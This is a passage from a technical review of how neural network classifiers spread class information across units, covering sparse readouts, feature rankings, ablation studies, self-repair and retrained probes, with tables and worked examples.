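where x_ij is feature j on picture i, scaled to mean zero and variance one, and β_j is its new weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalties, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between them. The squared penalty pulls less and less as a weight shrinks, so it seldom makes a weight exactly zero. The absolute penalty pulls with the same force λα however small the weight is. Write r_j for the covariance between feature j and whatever part of the target the other features leave unexplained. If |r_j| is no more than λα, the best β_j is zero. Otherwise its size is (|r_j| − λα)/(1 + λ(1 − α)).

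A feature can therefore lose its weight either because it is unrelated to the class or because other features already provide the same information about the class. Exact copies are an exception. The squared penalty spreads the weight across them, since two weights of 0.3 give a smaller penalty than weights of 0.6 and 0. A near copy that is slightly noisier can still lose all its weight.

Wong and colleagues fitted the layer at 100 values of λ, from the value at which every weight is zero down to a thousandth of that value. The order in which features enter the layer as λ falls ranks them for each class. For their comparisons, they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out pictures was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, they found that about 20 features per class, or about 1% of the original weights, are enough for an accurate layer, though different classes may use different features.

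Wong and colleagues then restricted each layer to its k largest weights and, separately, to only the remaining weights. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. The "robust" network was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the pictures. Places-10 has ten kinds of scene. The last three tasks use the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of sentences and to detect toxic or obscene comments.

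| Task | k | Dense: top k | Dense: rest | Dense: all | Sparse: top k | Sparse: rest | Sparse: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 74.03 | 69.78 | 10.84 | 72.24 |
| ImageNet, robust | 10 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 61.23 | 45.82 | 19.83 | 59.99 |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 10.00 | 77.40 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 50.92 | 90.37 |
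| Toxic comments | 5 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 83.33 | 82.33 | 50.00 | 82.47 |
| Obscene comments | 5 | 50.03 | 50.00 | 80.41 | 72.39 | 50.00 | 77.32 |

The dense "rest" column shows accuracy after the top-ranked features are removed and the readout is kept fixed. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%, the weights outside the top ten still classify 55.22% of the pictures correctly, nearly as many as the top ten do. Together, the low-ranked features therefore hold a good deal of class information that the network's original weights can use. On the sentiment task, removing the top five lowers accuracy by less than a quarter of a point, while the top five alone do little better than chance. On Places-10, the two groups of features must also succeed on many of the same pictures, which similar accuracies alone would not guarantee. One group is right on 83.60% of the pictures and the other on 81.20%,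 so both must be right on at least 64.8%.

However, the 55.22% is the accuracy using only low-ranked connections, and disabling the top units entirely could lower it. Ten features in total could hardly separate 1,000 classes, so k must count features for each class separately. A unit among the top ten for "cat" therefore loses its connection to the "cat" score but keeps its connections to the other 999. If it strongly lowers the "truck" score, it still helps to tell cats from trucks.

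The sparse "rest" scores are much lower even though the features are the same. The sparse layer gives most features no weight, so its "rest" consists of the few non-zero weights outside the top k. Its 10.84% on ImageNet therefore doesn't show whether the roughly 2,000 features per class that the layer ignores carry class information.

For obscene comments, neither part of the dense layer works alone, but together they reach 80.41% accuracy. This could be synergy, where the two parts carry class information only in combination. It could also be a shifted threshold, because removing either part may push every comment to the same side of the decision boundary. Half of the test comments are obscene, so a layer that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. Refitting the readout on each part separately would distinguish the two explanations.

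Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a network's behaviour from its features. Annotators saw images of five features that the robust network used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three pictures the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, compared with 33.33% for guessing. The sparse layer is easier to explain because its short list of features is nearly complete. But the list explains only the new layer, and the original network also uses features that are not on it.

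### Rankings for a single picture

Far fewer features can be enough when they are ranked separately for each image. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sort the last layer's features by their contribution to the class the network predicted. They start with only the class biases and add one feature at a time to all the class scores until the predicted class scores highest. The median number of features needed was one for ResNet-50, three for ViT-B/16, four for ConvNeXt-Base and seven for Swin-T.

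Features outside these lists are often active too. Geng and colleagues call a feature active for a class when its activation is at least as high as the lowest activation at which it made the list for that class. One ViT feature was active in 78.1% of the pictures assigned to a class but made the list in 10.0%. One ConvNeXt feature was active in 93.0% and made the list in 9.3%. In most of these pictures, the feature was active enough to have made the list in another picture of the same class, but larger contributions from other features were already enough to determine the class.

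A median of one can occur even when no single feature identifies the class, because the procedure uses the network's answer to choose the feature, and that alone can make the test succeed. Suppose we add one unit per class to a layer, and each unit always outputs 1 and adds 1 to its own class score. These units raise every score equally, so they change no decision. If every other contribution is below 1, the "cat" unit ranks first whenever the network answers "cat", and keeping only that unit gives "cat" again. Each added unit would pass the test but carry no class information, because its output never varies.

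*Activation shaping* avoids this problem because it ranks features by activation, without using the answer. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) used it in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to help a trained classifier recognise pictures unlike any in its training set. For each picture, they set the lowest activations in a late layer to zero and passed the rest on. Setting 90% of the activations in ResNet-50's last hidden layer to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 74.98%. At 99%, with only about 20 of the 2,048 values left, accuracy was still 64.98%.

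Most of the information the final layer uses is in which units are most active, and the exact values of their activations hardly matter. When Djurisic and colleagues kept the top 10% of activations and replaced each value with a random number between 0 and 10, accuracy was 73.51%. Removing activations does much more damage in earlier layers. Setting 90% of them to zero in the network's first block left an accuracy of 28.57%.

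It does not follow that 90% of the units are dispensable, because the treatment keeps a different tenth for each picture, and a unit at the bottom for a cat may be at the top for a truck. The test also doesn't measure how well the network would classify from the other 1,843 values, because it only ever keeps the top tenth. The treatment's original purpose was to detect unfamiliar pictures, and it worked well when the surviving values were also rescaled. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the network wrongly accepted 22.80% of unfamiliar ones instead of 58.41%. Newer methods have improved on this, and *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an error rate 4.91 percentage points below that of SCALE, another activation-shaping method.

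### Evidence against a class

Contributions can be negative, so a ranking that keeps the sign puts the strongest evidence against a class at the bottom, below features that contribute nothing. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) uses such a ranking. It multiplies each weight in the final layer by its unit's mean activation over the training pictures, sorts these contributions and sets the weights with the lowest to zero. Dropping 90% of ResNet-50's final-layer weights in this way lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.20% to 73.36%. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 94.50% to 94.38%.

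On ImageNet, dropping the lowest 10% of connections already reduces accuracy to 73.38%, and dropping the next 80% barely reduces it further. This is because the lowest 10% contains the large negative contributions, while the middle of the list contains the small ones of either sign. The bottom 10% is therefore a different set from the 10% with the smallest contributions in magnitude, and anyone experimenting on low-ranked features has to state which set they use.

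Sorting weights by absolute size would keep the large negative ones. This matters for recognising unfamiliar pictures, which was also Sun and Li's aim. When they dropped 70% of the ImageNet weights, the network wrongly accepted 52.81% of unfamiliar pictures if the weights were ranked by size and 34.75% if they were ranked by signed contribution. They attribute the difference to large negative weights, which can add noise to the scores of unfamiliar pictures.

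*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much channels in the hidden layers of ResNet-50 contributed to its output. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, the study used Integrated Gradients, approximated in ten steps, to calculate how much each position in each channel contributed to the highest class score. Summing these contributions over positions gave one number per channel for each image.

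They measured how unevenly these numbers are spread across channels with the Hoyer index. For n channels it is

(√n − L₁/L₂) / (√n − 1)

where L₁ is the sum of the absolute values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 0 when all channels are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. With 100 channels of which ten are equal and the rest zero, it is 0.76. In every layer Melander and colleagues examined, contributions were sparser than activations, and they became sparser with depth. Many channels thus respond to a picture without doing much for the answer. One reason is that a texture or edge can be present in the picture, and in the activations, without belonging to the object. But the same pattern would appear if a channel held good evidence about the object and the later layers relied on other channels.

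Within a channel, some positions may raise the score while others lower it. Melander and colleagues totalled the positive and negative contributions separately and found that, in early layers, channels with a large positive total also tend to have a large negative one. This correlation weakens with depth. In early layers, a channel's net contribution can therefore hide large opposing effects. For example, a channel with totals of +5.0 and −4.9 has a net contribution of 0.1, so it ranks beside a channel that barely affects the score at any position.

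To find channels that work together, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive part of the contributions instead of on the activations. They call each component of its dictionary a mode. For the class "black widow", disabling 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, choosing channels by contribution did this more efficiently than choosing them by activation. Keeping only the chosen channels preserved accuracy on the target class while the network failed on other classes, but this result is harder to interpret because a network that always answers "black widow" would also get every black widow right. Both tests use a fixed readout, so a class the network no longer predicts may still be recoverable from the remaining channels.

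### Weight size against accuracy lost

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared two of these rankings. Their "neuron" is a single connection weight, so their results do not apply directly to whole units. They tested convolutional networks, the small LeNet-5 and the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class Mini-ImageNet. They ranked the weights by absolute size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero on its own.

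Let S_w,m be the N_m largest weights and S_a,m the N_m weights whose removal costs the most accuracy, where m counts intervals down from the top. The overlap for interval m is

R_m = (|S_a,m ∩ S_w,m| − |S_a,m−1 ∩ S_w,m−1|) / (N_m − N_m−1)

For the top tenth, the overlap is the share of the most damaging weights that are also among the largest. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly above 25%, the highest of any tenth. Two unrelated rankings would give 10%, so size predicts damage better than chance, but about three quarters of the most damaging weights are not among the largest.

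The values for lower intervals are harder to interpret. By the last interval every weight is in both sets, so the formula's values must average 1 over ten equal intervals, whatever the two rankings are. The published curve never rises much above 0.25, so it must show something else, probably the share of weights that fall in the same tenth of both rankings.

Even the top figure is uncertain, because removing one weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy. With 6,000 test pictures, accuracy can only change in steps of a sixtieth of a percentage point, so many weights must tie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking by accuracy lost is noisier for the ResNets than for LeNet-5. This kind of noise pulls the overlap towards 10%.

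The largest weights matter a great deal as a group. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45.18 percentage points, compared with 6.33 for a random tenth and 1.27 for the smallest tenth. Dividing the largest tenth by a constant lowered accuracy by 79.33 points, but division exaggerates the contrast because it changes large weights more than small ones. These results are consistent with the low overlap, since many weights can be important together even when hardly any of them is important alone.

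Chen and colleagues also set each tenth to zero, held it there and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets recovered from the loss of any tenth except the top one. Without the top tenth, accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, although the abstract gives a milder figure of 10–20% below the baseline. Within the top tenth, the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. The paper gives no error estimates for these results. Unlike refitting only the readout, retraining the whole network can create new features, so recovery does not show that the surviving weights already supported the classification.

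### What a low rank leaves open

A low contribution shows that the readout makes little use of that feature by itself. It does not show how much class information the feature carries, because a readout can divide weight among features in very different ways and still produce the same class scores. For example, if units A and B are exact copies, then 2A, A + B and 2B are equal on every picture. A ranks at the top with 2A, level with B with A + B, and at the bottom with 2B, but it carries the same class information in all three cases.

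Training may even favour spreading weight across redundant units, so that each one ranks low. Many networks, including the image classifiers of Wong and colleagues, train with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights like the one in the elastic net. If a hundred units are exact copies of the class label and their weights must add up to 2.0, the penalty is smallest when each weight is 0.02. A single unit with a weight of 0.5 and only a rough preference for the class would then rank above every copy by contribution on a typical picture. A ranking by mutual information or by class selectivity would put the hundred copies first, because neither measure uses the outgoing weights.

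## Disabling hidden units in order of rank

Contributions are measured in an intact network. To test whether low-ranked units are enough for classification without the top-ranked ones, researchers disable units and measure accuracy again. Nearly all the experiments in this section use a fixed readout. In 2018, two of these experiments led to a dispute about whether units that respond to a single class matter more than others.

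### The dispute of 2018

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied what distinguishes networks that generalise, meaning that they do well on pictures outside the training set. They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. For some networks, they shuffled the labels of some training pictures, which the network could then only memorise. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training pictures. The networks trained with shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained with true labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, the five that generalised best also withstood the loss of units better than the five that generalised worst.

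A network could withstand losing units by copying the same evidence to several of them, whether or not it generalises. Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout encourages a network to make only enough copies to withstand losing the fraction of units that dropout disables. Consistent with this, their MNIST networks trained on shuffled labels maintained their accuracy until the share of disabled units passed the dropout fraction, then lost it quickly. Accuracy held up much better beyond that point in networks trained on true labels, so networks that generalise seem to have more protection than dropout requires.

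The dispute was about a second result. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit with a selectivity index between 0 and 1:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. A unit that is active for one class only scores 1. The index does not measure class information, as they acknowledge. With ten equally common classes, a unit that outputs 1 for five of them and 0 for the rest scores only 0.38 but carries 1 bit of class information. A perfect detector of one class scores 1 and carries 0.47 bits.

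They disabled units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index. On MNIST the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity hardly predicted damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Ranking units by mutual information instead gave similar results. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) explains the conclusion to general readers using the example of "cat neurons", units that respond only to cats, which were no more important than units with no obvious preference.

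Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the finding about overall accuracy but disputed its implications. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They also disabled one unit at a time, but measured accuracy separately for each class. Disabling an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over all scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

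These figures are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over classes. A drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, disabling the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. The largest drop was 50 points. Chance inflates these figures a little, because Zhou and colleagues used the largest drop among 365 classes for each unit, with 200 test pictures per class. If disabling an unimportant unit changed the outcome at random on 4% of the pictures, the worst-hit class would still seem to lose about 4 points. Chance could not plausibly produce a drop of 23 or 50 points. The most affected classes also fit what the units responded to. For example, disabling a unit that responded to waterfalls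 lowered accuracy most on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

A unit's selectivity predicted reasonably well how much accuracy the worst-affected class lost when the unit was disabled, but disabling more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less. Disabling a unit that matters for only one of 365 classes can't change overall accuracy much, so ranking units by overall accuracy lost puts it near the bottom, even if that class depends on it heavily. The total size of a unit's weights was a better predictor because it correlated positively with both kinds of loss.

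### Removing the top units for one class

Zhou and colleagues also disabled units one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of units had a negligible effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran both the removal test and the keep-only test on another network, VGG-16, trained on the same kinds of scene. To rank the 512 units of its last convolutional layer for a class, they set each unit to zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the network became at telling that class from all others. They ranked the units on training pictures and tested groups of units on held-out pictures,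 so a unit that ranked high by luck would not inflate the result. The test gives equal weight to the class and to everything else, so a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%. This avoids the weakness of the "black widow" test in the previous section. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

| Units disabled | Ski resorts against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
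|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% | — |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes followed the same pattern. Disabling the top 20 units for each class reduced average accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while disabling the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average.

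For ski resorts, the same 20 units are nearly enough to identify the class, and disabling them nearly destroys the network's ability to recognise it, so there is little redundancy that the fixed readout can use. The ranking method strengthens this conclusion because disabling units one at a time ranks units that can replace each other lowest, as with the perfect detectors A, B and C in the four-unit network. If the network had recognised ski resorts mainly through a large pool of such units, disabling the lowest 492 would have destroyed that ability, but it lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points.

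The remaining 492 units may still carry information about ski resorts. If the network counts as recognising a ski resort only when that class gets the highest score, and it hardly ever gives that answer for other scenes, then the accuracies in the table mean that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts when intact and about 7% without the top 20 units. A picture whose "ski resort" score falls just below its "snowfield" score counts as a miss, even if the remaining units still separate it easily from kitchens. Accuracy over all classes is still 52.6% with those units, so they carry plenty of information about scenes, and a refitted readout might well recognise ski resorts from it.

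Wong and colleagues found that far more accuracy remained in ResNet-50, which still scored 55.22% on ImageNet after they removed the ten largest final-layer weights for each class. But they removed only connections to that class, whereas Bau and colleagues disabled whole units. Wong and colleagues also ranked by weight size, which does not favour units that are hard to replace.

A unit that ranks low for ski resorts may rank high for another scene. The 365 lists contain 20 units each, so each of the 512 units appears on about 14 lists on average. Some units also carry information about classes that were not among the training labels. One responds to airplanes, although the labels include only scenes, such as airfields and runways. With a suitable threshold, this unit alone distinguishes ImageNet's two airplane classes from all its other classes with 85.6% accuracy, again weighting the two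 groups equally.

### Ranking by class information, layer by layer

Amjad and colleagues ranked units by information instead of by damage. Their networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST have two hidden layers of 100 units each, and their CIFAR-10 network has four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They averaged results over 50 training runs each for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and over 35 for CIFAR-10.

They first reduce each unit's output on held-out images to one bit. Most of their results concern ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, so the bit records whether the unit is active. From these bits they compute each unit's entropy, its mutual information with the class, and the divergence score described in the theory section. They rank the units by one of these scores and cumulatively set their outputs to zero, starting with the lowest-ranked units in one run and the highest-ranked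 in another. At each stage they measure the error on separate test images and compare it with the error after disabling the same number of random units.

One bit records only whether a unit is active, so a unit that is always active, but more strongly for cats than for dogs, would score zero. However, finer rounding gave similar results, so this limitation probably matters little here.

In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 units were active and had positive scores. Disabling all the others had a negligible effect, while disabling these 70 left the network unable to classify. The 70 units are therefore sufficient and necessary as a group, but this does not show that each one is necessary, and perhaps 40 of them would have been enough. The other 180 were apparently inactive, so disabling the 70 removes practically everything the layer passes on, which would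 make any network of this design fail. The low-ranked units in this layer, at least, appear to carry no class information.

The fourth hidden layer is different. Its top 100 units are enough for full accuracy, but the top 250 or so must be disabled before the network loses all ability to classify. Units ranked 101 to 250 must therefore carry class information that the final layer can use without refitting, though they are redundant for full accuracy. It is less clear how redundant they are, because the first number refers to full accuracy and the second to its complete loss. Based on these two numbers alone, units 101 to 250 could classify almost as well as the top 100 or barely better than guessing.

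Comparing removal orders cannot by itself show how a layer encodes class information. In two other layers, the second of the MNIST network and the first of the CIFAR-10 network, removing units by rank had about the same effect as removing them at random, yet Amjad and colleagues propose opposite explanations. They suggest that the MNIST layer is redundant, because each unit has high mutual information with the class and many may be able to replace one another. They suggest synergy in the CIFAR-10 layer, where units vary a great deal but individually have little class information. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the single-unit scores, because a layer of weak units can also be redundant.

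### Simpson's paradox

Within a layer of ReLU units, disabling those with high mutual information generally did more damage than disabling those with low mutual information. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relation, or the reverse. Amjad and colleagues attribute the difference to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. Four invented units are enough to produce it:

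| Unit | Layer | Class information (bits) | Accuracy lost when disabled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| R | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

Within each layer, disabling the more informative unit does more damage. Across all four units, however, the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.6. Real networks can have this pattern because units in early layers individually carry little information about the class, but all later layers depend on their output. Later units carry more class information and can often replace one another.

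When Amjad and colleagues ranked the units of both hidden layers together in networks trained on MNIST and removed those with the lowest mutual information first, accuracy fell faster than with random removal. In networks trained with dropout, it fell much faster, because almost all the units removed first came from the first layer.

Simpson's paradox does not explain the whole disagreement, because pooling units across layers cannot produce a negative correlation inside a single layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer of their CIFAR-10 network separately, the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers had none. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations using their mean and spread over a batch of pictures, may also contribute to the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and found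 that it makes units less selective while raising their mutual information with the class. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation between their scores and the damage from disabling units in networks with batch normalisation, and in those with sigmoid units. The evidence that informative units matter more within a layer therefore comes mainly from fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalisation.

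### Removing units in pairs

In the four-unit network, disabling A or C alone does not reduce accuracy, but disabling both reduces it by 50 points. When disabling two units together reduces accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, the units may be able to replace each other. In an exclusive-or pair, however, disabling either unit removes all the information the pair carries about the class.

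*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used this comparison on a very small MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of 94.6%. Disabling one unit in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by about 1 to 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. Disabling a pair sometimes lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two units' separate effects, most of all for units 4 and 16. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were misclassified only when both units were disabled.

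Meyes and colleagues interpret the excess as redundancy. The two units can stand in for each other, but they may carry different evidence. Suppose the network scores the correct digit, six, 3 points above the next-best digit, and two units contribute 2 points each to that margin, one by detecting the loop and the other by detecting the stem. Removing either unit leaves the answer right, but removing both makes it wrong. The most extreme of the 190 possible pairs also doesn't show how a typical pair behaves.

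A small drop in accuracy when one unit is disabled isn't evidence of redundancy. Four of the 20 units barely affected accuracy when disabled, and their incoming weights had hardly changed from their random starting values. The network apparently made little use of them, so there is no reason to think they duplicated information in other units.

In the much larger VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues disabled groups of channels with similar weights, which is a harder test than disabling random channels if similar channels can replace each other. The damage varied greatly between layers. Raising the share of disabled channels from 10% to 25% made little difference in one layer but did much more damage in several others. They then disabled a quarter of the channels in each of the two most sensitive layers and retrained the network, keeping all earlier layers fixed. One pass through the training data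 brought top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the network's top five answers) back to within a percentage point of the original. Even with about 80% of a layer's channels disabled, repeated retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points. As with Chen and colleagues' retraining, this recovery doesn't show what the surviving channels carried before they were retrained.

Random removal also makes it hard to tell whether a network represents a class redundantly or needs only a few units for it. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, studied small convolutional networks, including one for handwritten Japanese characters. Ablating units in that network's first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and only 0.4 on another. To explain a similar contrast between MNIST digits, they suggest that the less affected class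 may need fewer units, or that the network may represent it more redundantly.

### Selective units and active units

In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) compared class-specific units with random ones in a network that had learned from unlabelled audio. The network had 12 layers of 3,072 units each. They called a unit class-specific if its activity was distributed very unevenly over the classes of a task and it was active on a large enough share of the recordings of at least one class.

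Anger and happiness in acted speech shared 22 of these units. Disabling them reduced accuracy on both emotions and caused only minor changes elsewhere, whereas disabling 22 random units had smaller and more scattered effects. Classical music and jazz shared 26 units. Kawamura and colleagues emphasise that disabling these improved accuracy on country and pop, while disabling 26 random units made no difference.

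Disabling just 22 of 36,864 units has a visible effect. But the class-specific units had to be active often to be selected, and the random ones did not. Setting a barely active unit to zero changes almost nothing, so disabling the random sets may have been harmless because their units were less active. A random set with the same average activity would make a fairer comparison.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) treat selectivity and activity separately in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. In four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101), they divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a given class and how strongly they responded on average. For each group they trained a *linear probe*, a linear classifier for recognising the class from those units alone. They then disabled the group in the original network and recorded how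 many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes.

Disabling a group of units did the most damage when the units were both highly selective for the class and highly active. Disabling such a group in one AlexNet layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, though "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60. The probes did well with the most selective groups, including units that respond less to the class than to other pictures, but disabling those units did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

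The test was almost certain to suggest that these units carry class information the network does not use, because Hayne and colleagues measured the damage on pictures of the class itself. A unit whose activation drops for juncos is already close to zero on pictures of juncos, so setting it to zero changes little. The network may use the unit to avoid answering "junco" for other birds, in which case removing it would cause errors on pictures of those birds. The probes and the ablations do single out different units, but combining zero ablation with junco pictures exaggerates how much class information goes unused.

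### What replaces a disabled unit

Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean did considerably more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues also mostly used zero, but in a few cases they found the mean slightly less damaging.

Setting units to zero may disrupt the network less than setting them to their means, because many ReLU units output 0 on most pictures. A unit that outputs 0 on 90% of pictures and 5 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Setting it to zero changes its output on only 10% of pictures, while setting it to 0.5 changes it on all of them. If a hundred such units are all set to 0.5, the next layer receives a weak response from every one of them at once, which probably never happened in training.

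Mean ablation has the advantage of keeping the total input to the next layer at its usual average. Zero ablation lowers or raises that total with every active unit it removes, depending on the signs of the weights. In the theory section's example of 100 weak units, the total could then no longer reach the threshold, although the 20 remaining units still carried class information. Whether the mean or zero does less damage therefore depends on how often the units are inactive and on how later layers use their sum.

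Replacing a unit's value with its value on another picture avoids impossible values but can introduce false evidence. For example, a dog detector is inactive on a photograph of a cat. If the experimenter copies in the detector's value from a photograph of a dog, the "dog" score rises, and the network may misclassify the cat even though no evidence for the cat has been removed.

Unnatural inputs usually make the network look more dependent on the disabled units than it is. Class information then seems to disappear too early in the removal test, and too many units seem necessary in the keep-only test. Both errors underestimate the class information in the units that remain. The 2.1% accuracy over all scenes in Bau and colleagues' keep-only test is a likely example, because 96% of the later layers' usual input channels were set to zero. The 20 remaining units may carry more information about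 the other scenes than the test showed. Setting an already silent unit to zero, as in the junco example, instead makes the network look less dependent on the unit than it is.

### Later layers that compensate

Later parts of a network can also make up for some of the loss from an ablation, which hides part of the damage. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Most language models keep a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. If an experimenter disables one part, information can still travel past it, and later parts respond to the altered total.

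*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when an attention layer, which moves information between words, was disabled, a later attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with missing units cannot be the reason. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that several families of models also compensated when a single attention head, one of the parallel components of an attention layer, was disabled. The compensation was incomplete and varied a good deal between texts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

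Self-repair makes a disabled part look less important than it was in the intact network, and it can also create a false impression of redundancy. Let x be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. A unit m outputs 2x, and a unit b in a later layer outputs whatever is missing, max(0, 2x − m). The "cat" score is m + b. In the intact network b is always zero, so it carries no class information. With m disabled, b outputs 2x and the network classifies as well as before. The information was in x, and b began to pass it on only after the ablation, but an experimenter might conclude that b had held a spare copy of the class all along.

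Some self-repair happens without other components substituting for the missing one. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to the last normalisation step, which rescales the running total to a standard size. Suppose the total consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, giving it a length of 5. Rescaling the total to length 1 gives the parts lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. If the first part is missing, the second is rescaled to length 1 instead of 0.8, although it carries no more information. Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally weaken the model's leading answer but weaken it less when the evidence for it has shrunk.

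Whether self-repair affects the image results depends on the network's design. AlexNet, VGG-16 and the fully connected networks of Amjad and colleagues have no path around a layer, so any class information that reaches the output after an ablation must have passed through that layer's surviving units, whose activations are the same as before. Self-repair therefore can't explain why Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 units when 100 were enough. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a running total, so information can go around a block. A ResNet may therefore still classify images of a class correctly after losing units in one block because the information went around that block. To rule this out, an experimenter can record the surviving units' activations in the intact network and train a new classifier on them alone.

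## Training a new classifier on a subset of units

Training a new classifier, or probe, on the chosen units' activations in the intact network avoids two problems with ablation. Removing units gives later layers unnatural inputs, and other paths through the network can compensate for the loss. The probe's accuracy shows how much class information the units carry in a form the probe can use, whether or not the network uses that information.

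In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) compared refitting with ablation in small sequence models. Deleting the direction a probe used reduced task accuracy by nearly a third in models that track how deeply brackets are nested, but did little damage in models that judge whether a string has an odd number of ones. In both cases, a new probe trained on the altered layer was as accurate as the original. Neither result could show whether the network needed the quantity being probed, because the deletion had not removed it.

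### Random subsets of an image network's last layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, used refitted probes to test what they call the *diffused redundancy* hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a trained layer spreads and repeats its features so widely that many random subsets of its units do nearly as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks.

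Researchers took 30 networks trained on ImageNet, left the weights unchanged, and recorded the last hidden layer's activations on images from four other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog) and Flowers (102 kinds). For each dataset, they trained one linear probe on all the units and others on random subsets. They didn't use the networks' own final layer, which has 1,000 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, a probe on a random 20% of ResNet50's 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy.

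Their measure of diffused redundancy is the share of units that one can discard at random:

DR = 1 − f*/n

where n is the number of units in the layer. The number f* is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, at least a fraction δ of the full layer's accuracy. With δ = 0.9 and a full-layer accuracy of 80%, the subsets must average 72%. If 200 of 2,000 units are enough for that, DR is 0.9. Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes, with five random draws for each, so the values in the table are coarse. All are for δ = 0.9.

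| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
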